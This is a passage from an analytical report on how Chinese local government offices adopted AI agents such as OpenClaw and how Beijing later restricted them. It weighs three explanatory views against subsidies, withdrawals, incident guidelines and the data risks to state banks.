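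The known withdrawals had little to do with safety either. The eastern city moved from DeepSeek to Doubao because staff preferred it. Tencent will close QClaw, one of its versions of OpenClaw, on 24 December 2026, having stopped accepting new users three months earlier. It cited a business adjustment, according to TechWeb's *腾讯版小龙虾QClaw将停止运营* (2026). Some offices may have removed OpenClaw after receiving a notice to report their installations, without this becoming public.

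Few incidents have been made public, which may mean that they are rare or that they are poorly reported. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines from September 2025 that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines call for providers of generative AI services to monitor for incidents and review their own response. A district that runs an agent for its own staff isn't clearly a provider under these guidelines, and an official who reported a leak would be reporting a failure of their own office.

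### Scoring the three views

The view that local pressure wins predicted that offices would launch first and ignore warnings. The subsidies fit that prediction. Longgang kept promoting OpenClaw after the alert, at least one other city prepared to join in, and the only draft whose full text appears here had no security condition. Futian fits less well because it wrote safety rules early. The view also predicted that correction would come only after serious harm, if at all. But the restrictions on state bodies came about four months after OpenClaw's release, before any widely reported leak from a government office, whereas binding rules for the Internet Plus services took between two and more than three years.

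Beijing saw a danger and acted on it within weeks of the craze, which is the strongest evidence that central rules hold. But if they hold, offices should also have slowed down or stopped, and the evidence for this is a few anonymous descriptions of notices, which don't show what staff did after reading them. The best-documented office, Futian's, kept its agents and won praise for them.

Predictions based on the view that the outcome depends on the rule and the moment came closest. They were that internal tools would go largely unchecked until a warning prompted bans, which roughly describes March 2026. They were wrong that a scandal would come first and that the shutdown would be blanket, since some notices allowed OpenClaw with prior approval. The prediction about public leaks remains untested because no such leak from a government system has become widely known.

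None of the three views explains why Beijing restricted OpenClaw but not DeepSeek. Offices had installed both in a hurry, and outsiders could not easily see whether anyone had tested either system. Part of the reason is probably that an agent like OpenClaw can do more damage than a chatbot. The other part is whose data was at risk. OpenClaw was foreign software that could send a state bank's files out of the country, and the strictest notices reportedly went to bank employees and even the families of soldiers. Private users and companies received only advice. Patient records in a clinic's domestic AI system are a lower priority for Beijing.
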